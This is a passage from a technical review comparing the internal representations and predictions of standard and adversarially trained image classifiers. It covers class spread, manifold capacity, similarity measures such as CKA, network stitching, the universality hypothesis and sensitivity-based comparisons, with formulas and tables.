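The rows marked "with prototypes" give results for training that enforces the ideal angles. Each class has one vector, the prototype, which is both the centre of the class and its weights in the classification layer. Training pulls images towards their own prototype and pushes neighbouring prototypes apart. The angles came close to those of a simplex and the spread fell, but clean accuracy rose by only 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100. It was still below the standard network's by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100. Poorly spaced classes therefore explain little of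 the accuracy lost through adversarial training.

*RDI* (2025) seems to contradict the finding of wider clusters. It reports that almost all adversarially trained networks scored higher on its robustness index on five data sets, and suggests that images of the same class become more concentrated. But it suggests this to explain a single combined score, so the separate measurements of spread are stronger evidence.

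The final classification rule may matter too. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* compares an ordinary classification layer with a rule that picks the nearest class centre. After standard training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 with the ordinary layer lost its accuracy under a very small perturbation, while one with the nearest-centre rule kept most of its accuracy.

The paper's explanation is that a perturbation changes distances less than it changes weighted sums. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50's representations made an average angle of 66.8° with the weights of their own class and 90.0° with those of other classes. In a version trained with the nearest-centre rule, the angle to the correct centre was 74.3°. If a perturbation moves the representation by 10% of its length in the worst direction, the correct class's weighted sum changes by about 25%. The distance to the correct centre changes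 by at most about 8%, assuming the centre and the representation are equally long.

These percentages do not settle which label comes out, because that depends on comparisons between classes. By the expansion above, h is nearer to μ_i than to μ_j exactly when

2h·(μ_i − μ_j) > ‖μ_i‖² − ‖μ_j‖²

The nearest-centre rule compares a weighted sum of activations with a constant, as an ordinary classification layer does. An ordinary layer with matching weights would give the same labels under every perturbation. The extra robustness must therefore come from what the network learns when it trains with the nearest-centre rule, or from scores that make the attack less effective.

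### Perturbed copies of one image

*Manifold capacity*, a quantity from statistical physics, measures how easily a classification layer could separate one cluster from others, which the cluster's spread doesn't show. Here a "manifold" is a cloud of representations, which may come from all images of one class or from many perturbed copies of one image.

Suppose a representation with N activations contains P clouds, and each cloud is assigned at random to one of two groups. When P is small, a flat boundary can separate the groups without cutting through any cloud for most assignments. The capacity is the value of P/N above which this is no longer possible for most assignments. Three properties of the clouds determine it.

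- The *radius* R is the size of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, counting only the parts that affect where a boundary can go.
- The *dimension* D is the number of directions in which those parts extend.
- The *centre correlation* is the average similarity between the directions of the cloud centres. Clouds that lie in similar directions are harder to separate.

If the centres are in random positions, capacity depends approximately on the width κ = R√D alone:

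1/capacity ≈ ∫ (t − κ)² φ(t) dt, from −∞ to κ

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve. These examples follow from the formula.

| Radius | Dimension | Width | Capacity | Clouds separable with 100 activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single points) | – | 0 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 1 | 0.52 | 52 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 1.41 | 0.34 | 34 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 2 | 0.20 | 20 |

Doubling the radius therefore reduces capacity more than doubling the dimension does.

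*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* applies this analysis to perturbed copies of CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It covers Seguin and colleagues' standard and robust teacher networks and several of their students. In the non-robust networks, the clouds' radius grew quickly in the early layers and capacity fell. The dimension and the centre correlation were similar in all the networks. Perturbed copies thus spread farther in a standard network, but not in noticeably more directions. This dimension describes clouds of activations and is unrelated to the dimension of a class region in image space.

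The early growth is compatible with the 40% accuracy that Su and colleagues found in early layers, because the copies of one image can spread out considerably before many of them are closer to another class than to their own.

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) found a similar contrast between a standard ResNet-50 and one adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They made 50 perturbed copies of each of 100 images and measured the width of the cloud formed by each network's responses to the copies of an image. At a budget of 8/255, the clouds stayed roughly the same width through the layers of the robust network but widened in the standard one. They also measured clouds for whole classes, using 50 images from each of 50 classes. As attacks became stronger, these clouds widened faster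 in the standard network than in the robust one.

A network can also be robust without stable clouds. Dapello and colleagues tested a third kind of network, whose first layers imitate the primate visual cortex and add random noise to each response. These networks were more robust than the standard network without any adversarial training, even though their clouds of perturbed copies expanded. The noise makes the clouds of clean and perturbed copies overlap, so a weak attack produces representations that clean images also produce.

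### When accuracy and stability rank networks differently

Ismalej and colleagues compared 48 small networks for handwritten digits, three standard and 45 adversarially trained, and found that the network with the highest accuracy under attack had the least stable representations. This counts against the idea that a robust network's advantage comes from stable representations. The networks had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 activations, and were trained on 1,000 images. Each adversarially trained network was trained against one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets, with three seeds for each combination.

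The sign attack changes every pixel by ε, the "peak" attack changes only the pixel with the steepest gradient by ε, and the ℓ2 attack gives the whole perturbation a fixed Euclidean length. The researchers measured stability mainly by *normalised displacement*, which is the average distance a perturbation moves a representation divided by the median distance between two clean images. They also counted how often the original image was among the ten clean images nearest to its perturbed version. Both measurements used a three-dimensional summary of the last hidden layer.

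The peak-trained network was the most robust against its own training attack, but when measured by stability under all three attacks, it was the least stable of the adversarially trained networks at the three larger budgets. At the largest budget, the original image was among the ten nearest images only 30% of the time. The accuracy figures at the second-largest budget (an ε of 16/255 for the sign and peak attacks and 1 for the ℓ2 attack) explain the difference between the two results. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost.

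| Training | Sign attack | ℓ2 attack | Peak attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
| Sign | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| ℓ2 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| Peak | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |
| Average ℓ2 length of the perturbation | 1.33 | 0.76 | 0.32 |

Of the three robust networks, the peak-trained one lost the most accuracy in every column, where all three face the same attack. This was true even on the attack it had trained on. It is therefore the least robust by both accuracy and stability. When each network faced its own attack, the losses were 18.6, 22.0 and 8.9 points, and the peak-trained network ranked first because the peak attack is much weaker than the others. Ismalej and colleagues recognise that the opposite rankings come from giving each network a different test.

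A smaller difference remains between loss of accuracy and displacement. Under the largest sign attack, training on the peak attack removed 16% of the standard network's loss of accuracy but 28% of its displacement. Training on the sign attack removed 62% of the loss and 50% of the displacement. Neither measure can replace the other, because a representation can move far without crossing into another class or cross after a short move.

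These were very small networks on an easy data set, and the attacks had only one step. The researchers plan to repeat the analysis on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with convolutional networks and transformers.

### How wider clusters could change a label

An attack displaces an image's representation. An unaltered photograph has no such displacement, so the two networks can give different answers only because they place its representation differently relative to the classes or because their classification layers divide the space differently.

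The illustration below uses invented positions for one cat photograph on the line between the cat mean and the dog mean. In it, the robust network's cats are 1.67 times as spread out as the standard network's, close to the ratio implied by the CIFAR-10 measurements above. Each network assigns the photograph to the class with the nearer mean, so the boundary is at 5, halfway between the means.

| | Standard network | Robust network |
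|---|---|---|
| Cat mean and dog mean | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Standard deviation of cats | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Position of the photograph | 3.24 | 5.40 |
| Distance to the cat mean | 3.24 | 5.40 |
| Distance to the dog mean | 6.76 | 4.60 |
| Label | cat | dog |
| Share of all cats nearer the dog mean | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The photograph is 1.8 standard deviations from the cat mean in both networks, so it is equally far along each network's ranking from typical to doglike cats. If both networks ranked every cat in the same order, their decision variable correlation for cats would be 1, but they would still classify 4.5% of cats differently, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

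In this version of the account, the standard network is right about every cat on which the two networks disagree. For only the robust network to label a cat correctly, the two networks would have to order the photographs differently, with that cat more typical in the robust network than in the standard one. Such differences are likely to be common, since both Qian and colleagues' decision variable correlations and Seguin and colleagues' confidence rankings suggest them.

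The example is most plausible for classes that lie close together, as cats and dogs do in the standard network that *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* examines. It would fit the large increase in errors on cats after adversarial training.

No published study appears to have tested directly whether an image's position relative to the class means predicts disagreement between a standard and a robust network. One could test this by measuring, in each network, how much closer each image is to the nearest class mean than to the second-nearest. If the account is right, disagreements should be concentrated among images for which this margin is small in at least one network. The margin should also predict disagreement better than the network's confidence, which already reflects how close a decision was.

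The nearest evidence comes from Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*. For each test image, they found the 100 training images with the closest representations. They counted how often the network's label matched the class of most of these neighbours.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.4% | 99.99% | 81.0% | 98.0% |
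| Adversarial | 87.7% | 83.0% | 63.7% | 60.2% |
| Adversarial, with alignment | 96.1% | 88.0% | 76.1% | 63.6% |

On CIFAR-10, a standard network's label nearly always matched its neighbours' class, even when an attack had made the label wrong, so cluster leaping extends to test images. The robust network's label differed from its neighbours' class on 12.3% of clean images. Position among the classes therefore predicts the robust network's label less well, which weakens the nearest-mean account for the network whose labels most need explaining. However, the test used neighbours rather than class means, and when a cluster is wide or irregular, an image can have neighbours from one class but be closer to the mean of another.

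The last row shows Park and colleagues' own method, which trains the network to place even attacked images close to clean images of the same class. It raised the match with neighbours to 96.1%, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 1.86 points below that of standard training. This suggests that better-aligned classes would reduce disagreement with a standard network, provided that the improvement does not make the network less robust.

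The classification layer also affects the labels. Park and colleagues labelled clean CIFAR-10 images with the class of the single nearest training image in the robust network's representation. These labels differed from the network's own on 23.4% of the images, even though the two methods had similar accuracy (81.8% for the nearest image and 83.8% for the network).

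## When representations are alike but predictions differ

Networks with more similar representations do not always agree more often on labels. The most detailed test of this compares robust networks with one another. On ImageNet, robust networks trained with larger perturbation budgets had more similar representations, but they gave the same label to an ordinary photograph less often. Standard and robust networks agree on most photographs, even though their representations score very low on a common similarity measure.

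### Comparing two sets of representations

The activations of two networks do not correspond one to one, and one network may have more of them than the other. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), the most widely used similarity measure, therefore compares how the two networks arrange the same N images. Let R be a table of the first network's representations, with one row per image and one column per activation, and let R′ be the same table for the second network. After subtracting each column's average,

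CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ × ‖R′ᵀR′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The following steps give the same number.

1. For every pair of images, multiply their representations in the first network entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large if both images lie far from the average in the same direction.
2. Do the same for the second network.
3. Treat the two sets of N² sums as two long vectors, and compute the cosine of the angle between them.

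The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating, shifting or rescaling one network's representations does not change it.

CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the representations vary most. Suppose each network has two uncorrelated activations. The first separates animals from vehicles, has a variance of 9 and is identical in the two networks. The second separates cats from dogs, has a variance of 1 and has a correlation of only 0.5 between the networks. CKA is then (9² + 0.5²) / (9² + 1²), or 0.99. But if each network classifies images as cats or dogs by the sign of the second activation, the networks agree on only two thirds of the images, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

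Three other measures recur in this research.

- *Orthogonal Procrustes* rotates one network's representations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the distance that remains. Rescaled so that 1 means identical, it gives 0.84 in the example above.
- *Nearest-neighbour overlap*, or Jaccard similarity, lists each image's nearest neighbours in both networks and divides the number on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of ten with six images in common have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43.
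- *Representation topology divergence* compares how the images form connected groups and loops at different distances, and adds up the mismatches. It has no fixed scale, so it is useful mainly for trends.

Nearest-neighbour overlap describes the surroundings of each image. The other measures are global, meaning that they describe the arrangement of the whole set.

### Rebuilding an image from its representation

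Two networks can also have similar representations because they respond to different features that occur together. In *a better index of similarity*, Haydn Jones gives the example of one network that detects cat ears and another that detects cat tails. Most photographs that contain one feature also contain the other, so the networks' activations correlate and CKA is high.

*Image inversion*, which Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild their training images, separates such features. In Jones's example, the target is a photograph of a cat and the starting image, or seed, is a toucan. Changing the toucan image until its representation in the tail-detecting network matches the cat's adds a tail but no ears, because ears would not bring the representation any closer. The ear-detecting network does not respond to the result, so the similarity between the two networks drops. The search has to start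 from the seed and make small changes because many images, including the cat photograph itself, have the right representation.

Images rebuilt from a robust network usually look like their targets. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found this even for pictures unlike the training data in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, whereas images rebuilt from a standard network did not resemble their targets. In an example from *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, the target is a photograph of a fish. The images rebuilt from two robust networks have the fish's fins and texture but not the photograph's dark background, so the networks probably relied little on the background.

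### Standard and robust networks, layer by layer

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used CKA to compare every layer of a standard network with every layer of a robust one. They trained WideResNet-28-10s on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and ResNet-50s on two small subsets of ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Similarity between the two networks was very low on unaltered images from all three data sets.

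The two CIFAR-10 networks did not disagree often, even though their activations were very different. Their clean accuracies were 94.9% and 87.6%, so they must have given the same correct label to at least 82.5% of the test images.

The two kinds of network also differed in how similar their layers were to one another. In a standard network, nearby layers formed blocks with similar representations, and representations differed between blocks. In a robust network, these blocks almost disappeared, and even distant layers were similar. The effect grew as the perturbation budget used in training rose from 2/255 to 16/255, and widening the network had little effect on it. Cianfarani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the layers of a robust network are less specialised.

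Attacks changed the early-layer representations very little in both kinds of network. In the standard networks, up to the first third of the layers were largely unaffected, but the similarity between the representations of clean and attacked images fell almost to zero by the last layer. In the robust networks, these representations diverged only in about the last ten layers. These results fit Su and colleagues' finding that early layers of a standard network still place many attacked images nearest to the right class.

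Cianfarani and colleagues also compared networks on images made by attacking a robust WideResNet. The similarity between that network and a standard one dropped right after the input layer, even when both had the same architecture. Two robust networks stayed similar through the early layers and diverged in the later ones. The difference between standard and robust networks therefore seems to begin long before the classes form clusters.

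A network can use another network's activations even when the CKA between them is low. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, tested this by *stitching* networks together. They joined the front of one ResNet-18 to the end of another with a linear map plus a constant. They kept both networks fixed and trained only the map, using CIFAR-10. They repeated this at eight positions between the input and the output.

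With a map trained on ordinary photographs, standard and robust networks could be joined at every position, and the combined network's clean accuracy fell between those of the two originals. However, a network with a standard front and a robust end lost its robustness when the join came after the first few layers, and one with a robust front and a standard end stayed robust only when the join was near the output.

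Training the map on attacked images allowed two robust networks to be joined and stay robust. When one network was robust and the other standard, this training helped mainly near the output, where the standard network's last layers could replace those of the robust one. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to the clusters in the late layers, which are easy to map onto one another whatever features produced them. As evidence, they joined the front of a CIFAR-10 network to the last layers of a network for house-number digits, and the combined network still classified CIFAR-10 images well.

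Stitching compares standard and robust networks directly, but the map that joins them is trained to produce correct labels rather than to match either original network's predictions. It therefore does not measure how often the two networks agree.

### Robust networks of different architectures

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, used rebuilt images to compare networks across architectures. They report that the average CKA for nine standard ImageNet architectures was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on rebuilt ones. Much of the apparent similarity thus came from features that occur together in the photographs. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks*, independently proposed the same measure. They found that it detected shared invariances, which are changes to an image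 that affect neither network's representation, and that CKA alone did not detect these adequately.

On rebuilt images, the representations of networks with different architectures became more similar as the networks became more robust. Jones and colleagues concluded that adversarial training restricts what a network can learn so strongly that robust networks tend towards one universal set of representations. Later work calls this the *modified universality hypothesis*. If the hypothesis also held for predictions, robust networks would nearly always give the same answer.

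Jones and colleagues also found an asymmetric overlap between robust and standard networks. Springer and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their CIFAR-10 experiment, where a standard network could use many of a robust network's features but the robust network could use almost none of the standard network's.

This seems to conflict with the very low similarity that Cianfarani and colleagues measured, but the two groups used different images. An image rebuilt from a robust network contains the visible features that network uses, and a standard network responds to many of them. An ordinary photograph also contains faint patterns that only the standard network uses, which could make the two networks' activations very different. Neither group measured how often the standard and robust networks gave the same label.

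### Agreement among robust networks

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, by Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, tests whether the hypothesis extends to predictions. It covers up to seven convolutional architectures on each of ImageNet, ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 training budgets go up to 3 on the two ImageNet sets and up to 1 on CIFAR-10. Both networks in a pair always had the same budget and training data, so the study never compares a standard network with a robust one. Its results show how similarity changes as both networks become more robust.

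On ordinary photographs, the average agreement rate fell as the budget rose. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the networks' full sets of probabilities, varied more from pair to pair. On rebuilt images, the agreement rate rose with the budget instead. A network gives its own rebuilt image nearly the same representation as the target, so it usually gives both the same label. A second network will agree only if it detects the features that the first one added. More robust networks apparently share more of those features.

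Part of the decline on ordinary photographs may come from falling accuracy. Published clean accuracies for two of the ImageNet networks give these limits.

| Training budget of both networks | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50-2 | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 75.8% | 77.0% | 52.8% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 73.4% | 43.8% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 66.9% | 29.7% | 95.9% |

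The upper limit hardly moves, but the lower limit drops by 23 points because less accurate networks make more errors and have more chances to differ. If this pair's agreement fell from 80% to 75%, it would still go from 59% to 68% of the way from the lower limit to the upper one. Klabunde and colleagues report that their observed agreement rises on this relative scale. They give the rise little weight because agreement could reach the lower limit only if the networks almost never erred on the same image.

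Their objection to the scale is fair, but the raw agreement rate is not a neutral measure either. The falling rate is good evidence that robust networks do not converge on the same labels, but weaker evidence that they disagree more than expected from their accuracies. Error consistency (κ) would have helped to distinguish these two claims.

Representations followed a different trend from labels on ImageNet.

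| Data set | Similarity on ordinary photographs | Similarity on rebuilt images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | rises with the budget on all four measures | rises with the budget |
| ImageNet100 | high, but only nearest-neighbour overlap is significantly related to the budget | rises with the budget |
| CIFAR-10 | lower, and again only nearest-neighbour overlap is significantly related to the budget | rises with the budget |

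The ImageNet result holds for CKA and for similarity measures with quite different definitions, but it depends on the data set. The CIFAR-10 networks are also a poor test of universality because they differ greatly in quality. At a budget of 1, their clean accuracies range from 57.5% to 86.1%, so the best and the worst could agree on at most 71.3% of the images, even if their representations were as similar as possible given their accuracies.

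Average similarity across all images could be high even if the representations are similar only for the images on which the networks agree. Klabunde and colleagues checked this for the ImageNet networks with a budget of 3. For each pair of networks, they split the images by whether the two networks gave the same label, then measured similarity in each group.

The representations were *more* similar by all three global measures for the images that the networks classified differently. Nearest-neighbour overlap was slightly lower for those images, but the medians differed by less than one neighbour out of ten.

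A partial explanation is that networks disagree mainly on borderline images, where a tiny shift is enough to change the label. Two networks could arrange a group of such images in almost the same way and still label them differently. That would explain why similarity is no lower for the images they disagree on, but not why it is higher. The images they agree on and those they disagree on probably also contain different mixtures of classes, which can affect a measure based on the arrangement of the whole group. Klabunde and colleagues leave the question open.

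The result is evidence against a simple version of the geometric account, in which a low similarity score identifies the images that two networks will label differently. It does not rule out the version based on class means. CKA does not measure which side of a decision boundary an image is on, or how far the image is from that boundary.

### Retraining the classification layer

If the representations are alike, the different labels could come from the classification layers, whose weights need to differ only slightly. Suppose two networks give a photograph the same representation, h = (2, 1), and choose between "cat" and "dog" by the sign of a weighted sum of the two activations. Weights of 1 and −1.8 give a sum of 0.2 and the label "cat", while weights of 1 and −2.2 give −0.2 and the label "dog". The two sets of weights differ in direction by less than 5°.

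To test this explanation, Klabunde and colleagues removed the classification layer from each ImageNet network with a budget of 3 and trained a new one from scratch for 30 passes through the ordinary training photographs, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The retrained networks agreed with one another more than the original robust networks did, and even more than the standard networks. The exceptions were pairs that included a ResNet-18, whose new layer performed poorly.

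With the new layers, the networks lost clean accuracy and some of their robustness. Lower accuracy normally reduces agreement, which makes the increase in agreement more striking. But the experiment did not produce robust networks that were more consistent and just as good as before.

Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classification layers had too little time to converge. Earlier research found that layers near the input tend to settle before layers near the output. The representations of different networks may therefore become similar only late in training, when few steps remain for the classification layers to reach similar solutions.

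However, the experiment changed the training images and the optimisation method as well as the training time. The original layers were trained on attacked photographs, and the new ones on unaltered photographs. Any of these changes could have increased agreement. The new layers could also have become biased towards the same classes, which would raise agreement without improving recognition, as happened with the line drawings in the dispute over κ. Retraining the standard networks' classification layers in the same way would show whether the increase is specific to robust networks.

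The loss of clean accuracy may not be inevitable. Balogh and Jelasity inserted a linear map at different positions in a robust CIFAR-10 network and trained only the map on ordinary photographs. Clean accuracy rose at almost every position, but robustness fell. A map at the last position, just before the classification layer, has much the same effect as retraining that layer. The lower accuracy on ImageNet might therefore be due to how the new layers were trained, though the networks and data sets are too different to be sure.

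Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for a standard and a robust network. It would involve training new classification layers for both on the same photographs with the same method, then counting how often their labels match. If disagreement fell to the level seen between two standard networks with different seeds, the original classification layers would be the main cause. If it hardly changed, the cause would have to be in the representations. Cianfarani and colleagues found little similarity between the two kinds of network, so the classification layer probably explains less of the disagreement between them than it does among robust networks.

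### Comparing sensitivity instead of activations

One objection to these results is that CKA, when computed on test photographs, doesn't measure how networks respond to small changes in those photographs. Two networks could represent every test photograph identically, and so have a CKA of 1, but respond very differently to such changes. Adversarial training is designed to alter these responses, so CKA could miss the most important difference between adversarially trained and standard networks.

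Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, propose a measure based on the changes. They choose K ways of altering an image, such as K smooth warps. Let J(x) contain the rate at which each activation changes as the strength of each alteration increases from zero on image x. A network's sensitivity is summarised by the K-by-K matrix

G = average over images of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

Each entry on the diagonal is the average squared response to one alteration, and the other entries record how far the responses to two alterations overlap. After adding a small constant to the diagonal, the distance between networks f and g is

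d(f, g) = (1/√K) ‖log(G_f^(−1/2) G_g G_f^(−1/2))‖

and their similarity is exp(−d). If the two matrices are equal, the similarity is 1. Suppose K = 2, and one network's average squared responses to the two alterations are 4 and 1, while the other's are 1 and 4, with no overlap. The networks are equally sensitive in total, but they differ by a factor of four on each alteration. The distance is then log 4, or 1.39, and the similarity is 0.25.

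Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani applied the same matrices to ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Ten had standard training, and fifteen had adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255: five with ordinary PGD training, five with TRADES, and five with MART, which puts more emphasis on images the network gets wrong. In their main experiment, they used the matrices to find warps that affect one group of networks more than another.

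1. Compute the average G for each group on training photographs of one class, using 32 smooth warps.
2. Subtract one group's matrix from the other's, and find the two combinations of warps with the highest values and the two with the lowest.
3. Apply these combinations to new photographs, moving the pixels by an average of half a pixel or one pixel.
4. In networks that played no part in the first two steps, measure how much each combination reduces the correct class's lead in the logits.
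5. Subtract the average reduction for the second pair of combinations from that for the first pair, and compare the result between the two groups.

The table gives the resulting separation between groups.

| Groups compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Standard and PGD | 0.99 |
| Standard and TRADES | 1.22 |
| Standard and MART | 1.14 |
| PGD and TRADES | 0.28 |
| TRADES and MART | 0.22 |
| PGD and MART | −0.01 |

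In all three comparisons with standard networks, the chosen warps separated the groups better than random warps ranked by the same criterion, warps to which both groups were very sensitive, or warps chosen after shuffling the group labels. All the networks had the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain the separation.

The figures do not establish that standard and robust networks differ three or four times as much as two kinds of robust network do. The separation is measured in logits, and Seguin and colleagues found that robust networks usually have smaller logit gaps, so the same relative change would give a smaller figure for two robust groups. The subtraction in the second step also combines differences in overall sensitivity with differences in which warps matter most, so a standard network that was more sensitive to every warp could contribute to the separation. Yavari and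 Zamani Esfahlani define a version of G scaled to remove overall sensitivity, which would help distinguish the two effects.

In a supplementary test, the researchers checked whether a new network was closer to the standard or the robust networks already measured. Distances based on CKA also separated the groups strongly, which is consistent with Cianfarani and colleagues' results. The sensitivity measure has the advantage of identifying particular image changes to which the groups respond differently, and those changes still separate the groups on new photographs and in new networks.

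The experiment did not measure how often two networks chose different labels. The researchers measured changes in the correct class's lead, using only test photographs that at least 12 of the networks labelled correctly. Sensitivity alone cannot determine a label, because the label also depends on the size of that lead.

Still, real photographs of cats differ from one another in ways that are closer to smooth warps than to pixel noise, so a network's sensitivity to warps could plausibly affect how it labels new photographs. One could test this by computing the sensitivity distance, CKA and κ on all the test photographs for many pairs of standard and robust networks with similar accuracies. If sensitivity is the more relevant geometry, the sensitivity distance should predict κ better than CKA does.
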